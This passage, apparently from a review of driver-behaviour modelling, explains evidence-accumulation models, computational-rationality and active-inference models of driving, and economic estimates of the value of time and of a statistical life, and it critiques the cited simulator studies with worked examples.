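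A direct test of strategic reasoning would change only the other driver's rewards. In the ramp game, an empty lane beside the motorway driver might halve that driver's penalty for yielding, to 0.5. At β = 1, a level-1 ramp driver would still enter 38% of the time, because it assumes the motorway driver is level-0 and acts at random whatever the penalty. The share would rise from 53% to 66% for a level-2 driver and from 64% to 79% in a QRE. If real drivers entered more often when the lane was empty, that would count against the level-1 model. It wouldn't show that they think about other drivers' goals, because they might have learned from experience that people with an empty lane beside them tend to move over.

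## How do drivers decide when to act?

The softmax rule gives the probability that a driver on a ramp enters a gap, but not how long the driver takes to decide. A reward model can add a fixed reaction delay, but that delay does not depend on how attractive the gap is. In an evidence accumulation model, noisy impressions build up until they reach a boundary, and this process determines both the choice and its timing.

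The most common version is the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists developed for simple laboratory decisions. A running total x changes according to

dx = v dt + σ dW

The drift v is the average rate at which evidence builds up, and is positive when the evidence favours entering. The term σ dW adds random noise, which typically moves the total evidence x by σ in one second. The driver enters if x reaches the boundary +b and waits if it reaches −b. A starting point above zero represents a bias towards entering. The model also adds a non-decision time for seeing the other car and moving a hand or foot. The model needs only one boundary to describe the timing of a single action, such as braking.

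*Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 publications since 2014 that apply evidence accumulation to traffic. Nearly all use some form of the drift-diffusion model.

### How softmax follows from accumulation

Let u(x) be the probability that the total reaches +b before −b when it now stands at x. This probability already allows for every possible next step, so on average it does not change over the next instant. That condition gives the equation

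v·u′(x) + ½σ²·u″(x) = 0, with u(b) = 1 and u(−b) = 0

and its solution is

u(x) = [1 − exp(−2v(x + b)/σ²)] / [1 − exp(−4vb/σ²)]

For a driver who starts at zero, this simplifies to

P(enter) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2vb/σ²))

This is the softmax rule for two options. If the drift is c times the difference in reward between entering and waiting, the inverse temperature is β = 2cb/σ². A driver therefore chooses more consistently when they require more evidence before deciding or when their impressions are less noisy.

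Response times add information that the choices lack. The average decision time is (b/v)·tanh(vb/σ²). Multiplying v, b and σ by the same number changes neither choices nor times, so researchers usually set σ to 1. Here are two invented drivers:

| | Drift v | Boundary b | Enters | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty driver with a clear preference | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 s |
| Cautious driver with a weak preference | 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 3.05 s |

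An analyst who saw only the choices could not tell these drivers apart. With decision times as well, the analyst can estimate v and b separately and find that the evidence for entering builds up twice as fast in the hasty driver. Response times let the analyst separate caution from the rest of β, but not the size of the reward from the quality of the driver's perception, because a high drift can come from a large difference in reward or from a clear view of the road.

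The softmax formula is exact only if the drift and the boundaries stay constant while the driver decides. In traffic the gap keeps shrinking, so both may change.

### Left turns across an approaching car

Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula, in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, applied the model to drivers turning left in front of an oncoming car. Their drift is proportional to the gap minus a critical gap:

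v(t) = k[T(t) + m·d(t) − G]

Here T is the time in seconds until the oncoming car arrives, d is the car's distance in metres, and k sets how strongly the driver responds to the gap. This is a small reward model in which G is the critical gap, where the evidence favours neither option, and m is the driver's trade-off between time and distance, in seconds per metre.

The boundary falls as the car approaches:

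b(t) = b₀ / (1 + exp(−h[T(t) − T₀]))

The evidence threshold is close to b₀ when the car is far away and half of b₀ when T equals T₀, so a driver with little time left acts on less evidence. The sensitivity h sets how sharply the threshold falls.

Sixteen people drove through a virtual town in a simulator, each making about 120 left turns. At every turn the driver stopped at the line, and an oncoming car then appeared 90, 120 or 150 metres away and four, five or six seconds from arriving. Drivers went ahead of the car in 47% of 1,878 turns. They went more often when the car was further away in distance or time. When they went, they took longer to press the accelerator if the car would take longer to arrive.

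A model with a fixed boundary predicts the opposite, that drivers decide faster when the gap is larger, because the evidence builds up faster. With a falling boundary, a driver facing a larger gap also needs more evidence, which can outweigh the higher drift and slow the decision. Zgonnikov and colleagues fitted two simpler models with fixed boundaries, one with a constant drift and one with a changing drift. Both matched the drivers' choices as well as the full model did, but neither reproduced the pattern in the response times. They conclude that the changing drift and the falling boundary are both essential. But they did not test a constant drift with a falling boundary, so their comparison supports only the claim that the falling boundary is essential.

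They also fitted the full model to the group averages in eight of the nine combinations of time and distance and predicted the ninth. This tests the model on a new gap but not on new drivers. The predictions stayed close to the data. The largest error in response time was for the car that started 150 metres and four seconds away, travelling at 135 km/h.

If the boundary falls under time pressure, β should fall with it, and urgent decisions should be more random. Wang, Li and colleagues found the reverse in their lane-change study, but the prediction and the finding could both be right if the stakes of a lane change rise faster than the boundary falls.

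Zgonnikov and colleagues could not time the decisions to stay, because a driver who stays does nothing to show when they decided. In *Are you sure?*, Bontje and Zgonnikov (2024) gave 17 drivers one button for "go" and another for "wait". A truck blocked the driver's view and then moved off to reveal a car 70 or 90 metres away and 5.5 or 6.5 seconds from arriving. Each driver faced each combination of distance and time 20 times and, after every turn, rated their confidence in the decision from 1 to 5.

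The fitted trade-off m was 0.109, so ten metres counted as much as 1.1 seconds, and the critical gap G was 14.0. A car that starts 90 metres and 5.5 seconds away is at first 1.3 units above the critical gap but falls below it within half a second. Early decisions in the model therefore tend to be "go" and late ones "wait". The drivers behaved similarly. At the gaps Bontje and Zgonnikov used, their regression implies that "wait" decisions took 0.6 to 0.8 seconds longer than "go" decisions. They report no difference in average response time between the two, but the coefficient they cite applies to a car at zero distance.

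According to the same regression, the average "go" response takes roughly 1.5 to 1.8 seconds, while the fitted non-decision time averages 1.51 seconds. So according to the model, drivers spend most of the response time seeing the car and pressing the button. That leaves little time from which to estimate caution, and a small error in the non-decision time would change that estimate considerably.

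Bontje and Zgonnikov also tested a race model, in which evidence for going and evidence for waiting build up separately and the first to reach its boundary wins. It fitted choices and response times slightly better, with an error of 1.45 against 1.53, but it had ten parameters instead of seven. The models differed more clearly in how well they predicted confidence ratings. A model with a single total that kept accumulating for a second after the decision had a typical error of 0.11 points, compared with 0.26 for the better of two race models. But drivers gave the ratings after completing the turn, so the extra second may reflect what they saw while turning.

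Confidence may be an independent measure of how strongly a driver prefers an option. As the gap grew, drivers were more confident in decisions to go and less confident in decisions to wait, as expected if their preference depends on gap size.

The button presses also give reason to doubt the earlier method, which timed decisions by when drivers pressed the accelerator. Those times had a correlation of only 0.28 with the times when drivers pressed "go", and some drivers were pressing the accelerator before they could see the oncoming car.

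### A head start towards one action

A driver may lean towards an action before seeing any evidence, out of habit or because the action usually works. In a model fitted only to choices, such a bias looks like a preference. Suppose b and σ are both 1. One driver starts at zero and has a drift of 0.55 towards entering. Another has no drift at all but starts halfway to the upper boundary. The formula for u(x) gives both a 75% chance of entering, and their average decision times are:

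| | Time to enter | Time to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Drift of 0.55, no bias | 0.91 s | 0.91 s |
| No drift, starts halfway to entering | 0.58 s | 1.25 s |

A driver biased toward entering decides faster to enter than to wait, because the boundary for waiting is further away. Analysts can use this difference to detect bias when the evidence is constant. In traffic, decisions to wait can also be slow because the gap is closing, so it helps to vary a factor that should affect only the bias.

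Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov (2023), in *A cognitive process approach to modeling gap acceptance in overtaking*, studied how a driver's own speed affects the decision to overtake. They analysed 1,758 decisions by 25 people in a simulator, who could overtake a slower car when an oncoming car was 160 or 220 metres away. Faster drivers overtook more often and decided to overtake sooner, but they took as long as slower drivers to decide against it.

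The researchers fitted eight versions of the model to the pooled data and checked them against six patterns of this kind. When speed affected the drift but not the starting point, the model reproduced the choices but not the effect of speed on response times. Of the four versions in which higher speed moved the starting point towards overtaking, three reproduced all six patterns and one reproduced five. Speed therefore seems to act more as an initial bias towards overtaking than as evidence about the gap. But the participants chose their own speed, and some may have sped up because they already wanted to overtake. The bias would then reflect a preference they formed before the decision the researchers modelled.

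Bias is harder to estimate when nearly everyone does the same thing. In *Understanding Driver Cognition and Decision-Making Behaviors in High-Risk Scenarios*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 58 drivers in three simulated emergencies where they could brake or steer. When a car cut in 20 metres away, 54 braked and four steered. When the car ahead braked at 8 m/s², nine braked and 49 steered. When the car ahead swerved to reveal a stationary vehicle, 12 braked and 46 steered.

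For the cut-in, the model's fitted starting point is about nine tenths of the way to the steering boundary, and a strong drift towards braking has to offset it. Huang and colleagues interpret this as drivers first considering steering and then rejecting it. Only four drivers steered, so the data can hardly test this interpretation. The model has 11 adjustable parameters for the cut-in and 13 for each of the other emergencies, with only 58 responses to fit them to. In the third emergency, the model's average non-decision time is 0.92 seconds, which is longer than the drivers' entire average brake reaction time of 0.73 seconds.

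Huang and colleagues say that the model predicts decisions in the cut-in more accurately than conventional traffic models. Their own results contradict this for two car-following formulas that can only brake:

| Initial speed | Accumulation model correct | Car-following formulas correct |
|---|---|---|
| 25.8 m/s | 95.4% | 100% |
| 29.4 m/s | 95.9% | 100% |
| 31.7 m/s | 84.7% | 87.5% |
| 33.9 m/s | 87.5% | 90.5% |

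The accumulation model avoided every collision in the simulations, while the car-following formulas produced collisions in about 2% of runs at the two higher speeds. Avoiding every collision would be good in an automated car, but it is a small flaw in a model of human drivers, since two of the 58 drivers crashed.

### Does braking start at a threshold?

An older explanation of braking has no accumulation. The driver watches the car ahead grow larger and brakes when this looming reaches a threshold. Xue, Markkula and colleagues (2018), in *Using perceptual cues for brake response to a lead vehicle*, compared the two explanations. If L is looming and ε is noise, the threshold model starts braking when

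K[L(t) + ε(t)] ≥ 1

In the accumulator model, evidence A builds up according to

dA/dt = K·L(t) − M + ε(t)

and the driver brakes when A reaches 1. The constant M stands for evidence against braking, so weak looming does not add up to a response.

The threshold and accumulator models make different predictions about conflicts that develop at different speeds. Suppose looming grows steadily from zero as L = rt, ignoring M and the noise. Under the threshold model, the driver always brakes at the same level of looming. Under the accumulator model, A equals ½Krt², so the driver brakes after √(2/(Kr)) seconds, when looming has reached √(2r/K). If looming grows four times as fast, the driver brakes in a quarter of the time under the threshold model, but in half the time and at twice the level of looming under the accumulator model.

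Xue and colleagues tested 46 drivers in a simulator, each following a car that slowed nine times, at 2, 4 or 6 m/s². They analysed 336 of these events. They measured looming either as the growth rate of the car's image or as that rate divided by the image's size. Accumulator models fitted the distribution of response times better than threshold models with either measure, and both kinds of model fitted better with the second. Adding the brake lights as evidence improved the accumulator model's fit.

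The threshold model in this comparison had no delay between reaching the threshold and braking. If looming rises at rate r, a fixed delay of D seconds would add rD before the driver braked. A threshold model with such a delay could therefore also predict higher looming in faster conflicts, which would make it a stronger alternative to the accumulator. Bontje and colleagues point out that an ordinary regression on speed, deceleration and distance fitted the response times better than the accumulator did. However, the regression allowed for differences between drivers, while the accumulator had one set of parameters for all of them.

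Bontje and colleagues found seven publications that compared accumulation models with perceptual threshold models. Five favoured accumulation, one found a partial improvement, and one, on pedestrians crossing the road, favoured the threshold. Only three of the five fitted both models to the same data, and two of the five used the same dataset. Of the 28 publications in the review, 23 share at least one author with the review itself. The evidence favours accumulation for response timing, but independent groups have hardly tested it.

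Modeling more accurately when a driver acts does not necessarily improve predictions of what the driver does. In 2023, Schumann, Srinivasan and colleagues compared a gap-acceptance model that included an accumulator against a logistic regression and a contemporary machine-learned predictor. According to Bontje and colleagues, the accumulator model predicted trajectories better but decisions no better. No one tested the model without the accumulator, so it is unclear how much the accumulator contributed.

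### Steering by separate corrections

Most driving consists of small adjustments rather than single decisions. In a reward model with noise on each action, the driver usually chooses a new steering angle and acceleration ten times a second. Markkula, Boer and colleagues proposed in 2018 that drivers instead make separate corrections and leave the controls alone in between.

In one model of steering, the driver perceives a control error, such as heading slightly away from the lane centre, and predicts how that error should shrink after the last correction. Any difference between the perceived and predicted errors is a prediction error, which accumulates with noise until it reaches a boundary. The driver then makes one steering correction, and accumulation begins again. A large prediction error triggers a correction quickly, while a small one may persist for some time. The accumulator determines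 only when the driver corrects, and another part of the model determines by how much.

The steering data came from only eight drivers. Bontje and colleagues report that a model of separate corrections described the steering better than a model of continuous control. The timing of the corrections tentatively favoured accumulation over a model in which the driver reacts at a fixed error and then pauses. In 2023, Goodridge and colleagues found that when drivers began steering into a bend depended on how fast the error grew, as accumulation predicts. They compared the patterns but did not fit either model.

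Durrani and Lee's 2024 error-accumulation model of car following reproduced drivers' intermittent adjustments. It had lower moment-to-moment error than conventional models only when the driver was approaching a stopped vehicle. The stepwise accelerations in Siebinga and colleagues' merging experiment are also consistent with intermittent control.

Intermittent control affects both the weights that an analyst recovers and their standard errors. If a driver corrects the steering every 1.5 seconds for 15 seconds, a 150-frame recording contains only ten decisions. As with persistent errors, counting every frame as a new choice makes the analyst too confident, here with standard errors too small by a factor of about four. The weights can also be wrong. The car may wander from the lane centre between corrections, which looks like indifference to lane position. Each correction then produces a burst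 of jerk, which looks like indifference to comfort. A driver who cares about both could still produce this pattern because the error takes time to reach the boundary.

### Separating preference from caution and habit

An accumulation model represents preferences mainly in the drift, and the ratios of the drift coefficients are the trade-offs between features. If the analyst leaves out a changing boundary or a bias, the estimated drift will also reflect its effects, which can change the estimated trade-offs. But if the analyst includes both, several combinations of parameters may fit equally well.

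Findings are mixed on whether the boundary, the amount of evidence a driver needs before acting, falls during a decision. Zgonnikov and colleagues needed a falling boundary to explain response times in their left-turn study, but it did not improve the fit in a later left-turn study by an overlapping team, in which cars sped up or slowed down. Mohammad and colleagues used falling boundaries in all their 2023 models, but in 2024 they found that a fixed boundary fitted the same overtaking data about as well. Two other studies, one of drivers at yellow lights and one of pedestrians, estimated the boundary separately for each situation. Both found that people needed the least evidence when the time available was intermediate, a pattern that the falling boundaries in these models cannot produce.

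Even a good fit would not show that caution had changed, because an analyst cannot distinguish a falling boundary from amplified evidence using only choices and response times. Suppose that urgency multiplies the accumulated evidence x by a growing factor g(t). The driver then acts when g(t)·x reaches a fixed boundary b, which is also when x reaches the falling boundary b/g(t).

Fourteen of the 28 publications fitted one set of parameters to all drivers' responses together. If half of the drivers are hasty and half are cautious, the combined response times may not describe any actual driver. Only ten publications tested an accumulation model on data not used for fitting.

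The tests also cover a narrow range of driving. Most use simulator data. Only seven publications use data from real traffic, and some of those use it only as a benchmark. The results for two options do not automatically extend to a ramp driver with three. A race model with one accumulator per option can represent that choice, but its choice probabilities do not necessarily follow the softmax rule.

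Boundaries and biases can also reflect preferences. A driver who dreads a collision might evaluate the gap the same way as other drivers but require more evidence before entering, or start with a bias toward waiting. A driver who is late for work might accept less evidence to save time. An analyst who infers preferences only from the drift would then underestimate how much these drivers care about safety or time.

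Experiments could separate the influences on a driver's decision by changing one at a time. Fog makes the evidence worse without changing what a driver gains from an earlier arrival, so it should mainly reduce the drift. A deadline changes the value of time but not the view of the road. If the deadline changed only the boundary, a model that estimated preferences from the drift alone would miss the change in the value of time.

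## What happens when limits of perception, attention and planning are modelled together?

A drift-diffusion model summarises what a driver sees and wants in a few parameters, whereas computational rationality represents each limit separately. It assumes that people choose the actions that maximise reward given their noisy sight, limited attention and delayed movements. A late merge may then be the best a driver can do with a poor view of the car behind, so explaining it does not require an unusual preference or a random error.

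### Deciding without seeing everything

The usual mathematical form is a partially observable Markov decision process. The world is in some state s, but the driver receives only an observation o, with probability p(o | s). From successive observations the driver forms a belief b, which gives a probability for every possible state. After an action a and a new observation, the belief becomes

b′(s′) ∝ p(o | s′) Σ p(s′ | s, a) b(s)

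where the sum runs over the earlier states s. The driver picks the action with the highest expected total reward under this belief.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver on a ramp thinks there is a 70% chance that a gap is long enough. Entering gives a reward of 4 if it is and −10 if it is not, so the expected reward is −0.2. Waiting gives zero. A glance over the shoulder would show whether the gap is long enough, but the lost time reduces the reward by 0.5. Looking first therefore has an expected reward of 0.7 × 4 − 0.5 = 2.3, so the driver looks. An analyst who assumes that drivers see everything would attribute half a second of hesitation beside an open gap to caution.

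There are too many possible beliefs about real traffic to calculate the best action for each one. Reinforcement learning instead finds a good policy by trial and error. A neural network drives through many simulated encounters, and the algorithm adjusts it to favour actions that led to more reward. Because the simulation includes the limits, the network learns to compensate for them, for instance by slowing down when its view is poor.

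This approach reverses the usual inference, because researchers choose most of the reward themselves and estimate the limits from the recordings. They vary the size of the network's limits during training and give the network that size as an extra input. They can then search for the limits that best reproduce a person's behaviour without training a new network for each candidate.

### A zebra crossing in Leeds

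In *Explaining human interactions on the road by large-scale integration of computational psychological theory* (2023), Markkula, Lin and colleagues manually combined theories of noisy perception, evidence accumulation and game-theoretic reasoning in one model. Wang, Dogar and Markkula report in *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints* (2025) that this model reproduces several observed behaviours, and that modelling even a simplified encounter, with a pedestrian and a driver on straight perpendicular paths, required more than one of these theories. This is evidence against explanations based on a single theory, but it does not rule out other combinations.

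Wang and colleagues replaced the hand-built decision process with reinforcement learning. A simulated pedestrian and a simulated driver learned together, each adapting to the other. The human data came from a zebra crossing in Leeds. The researchers narrowed records of 311 pedestrians and 49,167 vehicles to 34 encounters between one pedestrian and one car that were little influenced by anyone else, and used six seconds of each.

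The visual limit is noise in the angle below the horizon at which one agent sees the other. The same error in this angle causes a larger error in distance when the other agent is farther away. With noise of 0.01 radians, a pedestrian at the crossing misjudges a car's position by about 0.6 metres when it is 10 metres away, 2.2 metres at 20 metres and 8 metres at 40 metres. The pedestrian also chooses where to look, and the noise is nearly eight times as large for a car 10 degrees from the centre of gaze. Both agents reduce the noise by combining each new observation with a prediction from earlier ones.

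Under the motor limits, the pedestrian can change speed only at the start of a step and loses reward for the effort of walking. The driver's acceleration approaches its target gradually.

Wang and colleagues set the main rewards by hand. Arriving earns 40 minus 0.5 for each second taken, a collision costs 40, and a driver who fails to yield loses 30, as much as for a minute's delay. They fitted only eight numbers to the recordings, namely the mean and spread of the visual and motor parameters for pedestrians and for drivers. Then they compared versions of the model with and without each group of limits (lower is better in every column):

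| Model | Mismatch with observed behaviour (negative log-likelihood) | Average distance from the real path | Distance at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 3.57 | 5.17 m | 11.79 m |
| Visual limits only | 3.28 | 4.60 m | 11.36 m |
| Motor limits only | 3.19 | 5.61 m | 9.41 m |
| Both | 2.42 | 2.87 m | 5.41 m |
| Imitation learning | 3.92 | 5.92 m | 11.54 m |

Visual limits improve the mismatch score by 0.29 on their own but by 0.77 when motor limits are already in the model, so their contribution depends on what else is modelled. Without motor limits, the pedestrian hurries across and always goes first, so a blurred view of the car hardly matters. With motor limits, the pedestrian and driver have to negotiate who goes first. Drivers with only motor limits brake early and sharply, and adding visual noise makes their braking more gradual. But in encounters where the real car crossed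 before the pedestrian, the pedestrian still usually crosses first in the full model.

The comparison does not separate limits from preferences. Removing the motor limits also removes the cost of effort from the reward, and Wang and colleagues think this is probably why those versions fit walking speed so badly. An agent with perfect motor control and a cost of effort in its reward might recover much of the improvement in fit. The pedestrian's fitted "motor" parameter is the reward weight on effort, and it would probably have been higher if the researchers had set a higher cost for each second. They tried to estimate the cost of time from the data, but training became slower and less stable.

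The models were also scored on the same encounters used to fit them. A check with separate training and test data gave the same ranking, but it split the recordings into two-second pieces, so pieces of one encounter could end up in both sets. Beating imitation learning is weak evidence, because 34 encounters are very few for a method that has to learn everything from examples.

### Taking back control from the car

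A driver's limits may change within seconds. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 people aged 20 to 35 in a simulator. An automated car approached roadworks at 100 km/h and gave the driver four to ten seconds' warning to take over. In most conditions the driver was watching a video, playing a phone game or reading. The study recorded 1,312 takeovers, and its figures imply that about 350 ended in a collision.

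The model has noise in perceived distances, a delay of up to two seconds between choosing and carrying out an action, and "looming aversion". The last is an extra term in the reward:

−c · tanh(1/T)

Here T is the estimated time until the driver reaches the vehicle ahead, and c sets how strong the aversion is. The researchers trained the network in simulated traffic. During each human takeover, they repeatedly estimated the limits and c from the last half second of driving and used these estimates to predict the next three seconds.

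Across 200 of the collisions, the model gave a warning at least half a second ahead in 89.5% of cases, compared with 41.5% for a network trained without the limits and 22.0% for a method that assumed constant speed and heading. For warnings at least two seconds ahead, the figures were 58.5%, 0% and 15.0%.

These figures cover only takeovers that ended in a collision. A model that always predicted a crash would score 100%, so the false-alarm rate is also needed to judge the results. The comparison also removed perceptual noise, delay, looming aversion and continual updating all at once. Updating alone could explain much of the advantage, because a model that keeps adjusting four parameters to fit a driver's latest movements may predict the next ones well even if the parameters don't represent what their names suggest.

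Looming aversion, like walking effort, is as much a preference as a limit. At its highest setting, c = 10, each tenth of a second spent one second from the vehicle ahead incurs a penalty of 7.6. The penalty for a crash is 8, though a crash also forfeits the reward of 100 for arriving. The estimate of c can therefore include much of what another analyst would call the safety weight.

Sun and colleagues recorded eye movements to check the parameters against something other than driving. On average, more than three quarters of the periods in which the model inferred unusually noisy perception overlapped with a period of abnormal gaze. For looming aversion, the average was about two thirds. But the criteria were generous. For the spread of gaze, the lowest 10% and the highest 25% of values counted as abnormal, and any overlap, however brief, counted as a match. Shifting one record by a random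 amount of time would show how many matches to expect by chance.

### Overlooking part of the scene

Noise blurs what a driver sees, whereas inattention can remove an object altogether. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who plans with a simplified picture of the scene. The picture C is the set of objects that the driver takes into account, and its probability is

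P(C) ∝ exp(V(C) − |C| + Σ hⱼnⱼ(C))

V(C) is the reward the driver would actually get by acting on this picture, and |C| is the number of objects in it, so each object adds one unit of effort. nⱼ(C) is the number of objects of type j in the picture, and hⱼ is the driver's bias towards noticing them.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that considering the car behind a gap raises the driver's reward by 3, while considering a parked van does not change it. If the effects are additive, an unbiased driver notices the car 88% of the time and the van 27%. With a bias of −2 against cars behind, the driver notices the car only half of the time and otherwise merges as if it did not exist. An analyst who assumed full attention would conclude that the driver cares little about making others brake.

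Attention-aware inverse planning estimates drivers' attentional biases from their behaviour. Banerjee and colleagues first tried it on 1,000 simulated drivers in a grid world with ice, traffic cones and parked cars. The method recovered biases about ice and cones well but was less accurate for parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is 100, so drivers usually benefit from noticing one whatever their bias, and their behaviour therefore gives little information about that bias.

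They then asked whether standard IRL could explain inattention as a preference. A simulated driver who tended to overlook ice made 100 trips, crossing each of two icy patches about equally often. The IRL model was given the true reward and could add a bonus for driving on ice. They also fitted β, along with a rate of random choices and a discount factor. The fitted model was noisier than the driver, sometimes missed the goal and mostly crossed only the first patch. A bonus can make ice attractive, but a fully attentive driver still plans for the risk of slipping, which the inattentive driver does not foresee. The example shows that a change in reward cannot always reproduce the effects of limited attention, at least with this small set of possible rewards.

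The last test used ten traffic scenes recorded by the company Waymo. Other vehicles followed their recorded paths, but a neural network drove the car being modelled. The method recovered the biases of 215 such simulated drivers. It needed about 12 minutes of driving from each, far longer than a vehicle usually stays in view in overhead video. Banerjee and colleagues also assumed that the reward was known and that attention stayed fixed throughout a trip, and they did not fit the method to any human driving.

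### Plans revised when surprise builds up

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, replaces the reward with preferred observations. A driver expects and prefers to see a clear road passing at a certain speed, and acts to make that come true. Each plan has an expected free energy, which the driver tries to minimise:

G(plan) = −Σ [pragmatic value + epistemic value]

The sum covers the predicted moments of the plan. Pragmatic value measures how well the predicted observations match the preferred ones, so it serves as a reward. Epistemic value measures how much the observations would reduce the driver's uncertainty. Information therefore has value in itself here, whereas the ramp driver glanced over the shoulder only because the information would lead to a better merge.

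In the collision-avoidance model by Schumann and colleagues, pragmatic value is high when the simulated driver keeps a desired speed, stays in lane, brakes and steers gently, avoids collisions and keeps a safety margin. The driver judges distance and speed from the size of the other vehicle's image and how fast it grows, and cannot detect growth slower than a threshold. The driver also expects others to obey traffic rules until they visibly break them.

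Searching for a new plan takes effort, so the driver keeps the current one until enough evidence builds up against it. At each step t,

Eₜ = Eₜ₋₁ + k(H · g_max − Σ g)

H is the number of predicted moments, g is the pragmatic value of each, g_max is the best possible value, and k is a constant. The bracketed term is the surprise, meaning how far the plan falls short of the future the driver would most prefer. When E reaches a threshold, the driver compares a limited number of new plans. If k = 1 and the threshold is 12, the driver replans after six steps in a mild conflict with a shortfall of 2 per step, and after two steps in a severe one with a shortfall of 6 per step.

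Schumann and colleagues adjusted the parameters by hand to reproduce human behaviour in two scenarios. In the first, the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. Across 896 simulations, response times lengthened with the initial gap much as they did in a meta-analysis of human experiments. The model also braked harder when a collision was closer, as drivers did in recordings from the United States and Africa. In one simulated response of 1.4 seconds, perceiving the braking took 0.6 seconds, accumulating enough surprise took another 0.6, and pedal movement took the remaining 0.2.

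In the second scenario, an oncoming car crosses into the driver's lane. The human data came from a British simulator study, with 21 or 22 responses to each of three versions. When the car crossed steeply, most people escaped towards the opposite lane. When it crossed only slightly, they steered towards the shoulder. At the angle in between, most crashed. The model reproduced all three patterns and the typical response times of about four seconds, but in the slight incursion it usually steered at least half a second later than people did.

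In one test, the modelled driver could compare ten times as many plans while the other limits stayed the same, and crashes at the middle angle fell from 82.3% to 51.6%. Limited planning therefore contributes to the model's crashes, but uncertainty about where the other car will go must explain many of the rest.

The third scenario, in which a car turns right on red into the driver's lane, is a stronger test because Schumann and colleagues did not readjust the model's parameters. They compared the model with the first responses of 52 people in a Canadian simulator, 26 in each of two versions. They conclude that the model closely reproduces the main effects in both simulator studies.

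Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion in an active inference model of human driving*, add two measures of emotion. Valence, or how pleasant the driver feels, is the predicted pragmatic value of the current plan minus what the driver recently expected. Arousal depends on the predicted probability p of a collision. Apart from a constant factor, it is

−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Schumann and colleagues ran 128 simulations of an oncoming car and 128 of an intersection. In half of them, the other driver obeyed the rules. When the other driver did not, the simulated driver's arousal rose and valence fell until it found a way out of the situation. The researchers report that these changes correspond to emotional patterns found in similar situations, but they compared them only qualitatively and did not fit them to drivers' ratings.

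The formula also implies, oddly, that a driver with a 99% chance of crashing is as calm as one with a 1% chance, because arousal is highest when p is 50% and falls as a crash becomes certain. Neither measure enters the equations for choosing a plan, so the extension describes how a driver might feel without changing how the driver behaves, and it cannot improve the fit to recorded driving.

### Can a good fit identify the mechanism?

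The main objection to all these models is that one mechanism can make up for a mistake in another. For example, the simulated response would still take 1.4 seconds if perception took 0.2 seconds and accumulation took 1.0. When the reward is set by hand, the fitted limits also have to compensate for any error in it. Armstrong and Mindermann's result therefore also applies when the reward is fixed and the limits are fitted, because only the combination of the two can be tested against the data.

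The studies differ in how much they estimated from people and in which limits they tested:

| Study | Fitted to people | Assumed | Changed in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Means and spreads of four parameters, including the weight on walking effort | The other rewards and the form of each limit | Visual limits, motor limits and both |
| Sun and colleagues | Four parameters, including looming aversion, updated during each takeover | The other rewards and the form of each limit | All limits removed, together with the updating |
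| Banerjee and colleagues | Nothing | The reward, the possible biases and fixed attention | Full attention with noise and extra rewards |
| Schumann and colleagues, on collision avoidance | Parameters adjusted by hand in two scenarios | The kinds of preference and the traffic rules that others follow | Ten times as many plans |

Wang and colleagues come closest to answering the objection, because they tested each group of limits with and without the other. Removing only one group from the full model would have shown that the group matters, but not whether its effect depends on the other group. They acknowledge that their groups are coarse. The motor group combines the pedestrian's steps and effort with the driver's delayed acceleration, and the visual group combines noise, gaze and the averaging of successive observations. Testing every combination of these six parts would take 64 models.

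Researchers should also refit the remaining parameters of each reduced model and test it on drivers not used for fitting. Otherwise a poor score may show only that the other parts were tuned to work with the removed limit. As a further control, researchers could replace a limit with something equally flexible but without psychological meaning. For the takeover model, that could be an adjustable error in steering and braking, updated as often as the original parameters. If this version predicted collisions equally well, the original model's success would be no evidence for perceptual noise or delay.

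Varying the assumed reward would test the other half of the objection. If doubling the collision penalty halves the estimated visual noise, the estimate does not measure eyesight. Researchers could also measure a limit outside traffic, for example by testing how accurately each participant judges the distance of a car in a photograph or simulator. They could then set each participant's visual noise in the model to the measured value and check whether people with poorer distance judgement leave the gaps the model predicts.

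## What do speed and gap choices reveal about the value of time and safety?

Models of perception and attention mostly fix the reward and estimate the driver's limits. Economists who study driving usually assume instead that drivers judge the consequences of a speed correctly, and infer what drivers want from the speeds they choose. They express these preferences in money, which gives the reward weights a common unit.

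The value of travel time is the amount a person would pay to shorten a journey by an hour. Dixit, Jian and colleagues (2019) distinguish it from the value of time, which is what an extra hour in the day would be worth. But transport researchers often use the two terms interchangeably.

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is what people will pay for a small reduction in the risk of dying, expressed per death prevented. If 100,000 people would each pay €70 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, their VSL is €7 million, the total they would pay to prevent one expected death. The VSL is not the amount anyone would pay to save a particular person.

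### The cost of a faster kilometre

At a speed of v km/h, a driver's cost per kilometre is

C(v) = w/v + P·g(v) + F(v) + V·r(v)

Here w is the value of an hour, P the price of fuel, g the fuel used per kilometre, F the expected fines, r the chance of a death and V the VSL. Injuries and damage to the car add similar terms. As *Trade-Off Decisions in Selecting Driving Speeds* points out, a driver who cared only about time would probably go as fast as the car and the road allowed. A driver who minimises C stops speeding up when the time saved is worth no more than the added costs:

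w/v² = P·g′(v) + F′(v) + V·r′(v)

The left side is the value of the time saved per kilometre by going 1 km/h faster. On the right, g′, F′ and r′ are the rates at which fuel use, fines and risk rise with speed.

Suppose a driver chooses 100 km/h and values an hour at €15. Going 1 km/h faster would save 0.36 seconds per kilometre, or 99,000 hours over a billion kilometres, worth €1.485 million. If the risk is 5 deaths per billion kilometres and rises with the fourth power of speed, the extra 1 km/h would also cause 0.203 more deaths over that distance. If we ignore fuel and fines, the driver's implied value of a statistical life (VSL) is €1.485 million/0.203, or about €7.3 million. If the driver perceives only half that risk, the same speed implies a VSL of about €14.6 million.

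Leaving out fuel overstates the driver's concern for safety. If driving 1 km/h faster also uses 0.04 litres more fuel per 100 kilometres, at €1.50 a litre, fuel accounts for €600,000 of the €1.485 million, and the implied VSL falls to €4.4 million.

When time and death are the only costs and risk rises with the nth power of speed, the condition simplifies to

V·r·v = w/n

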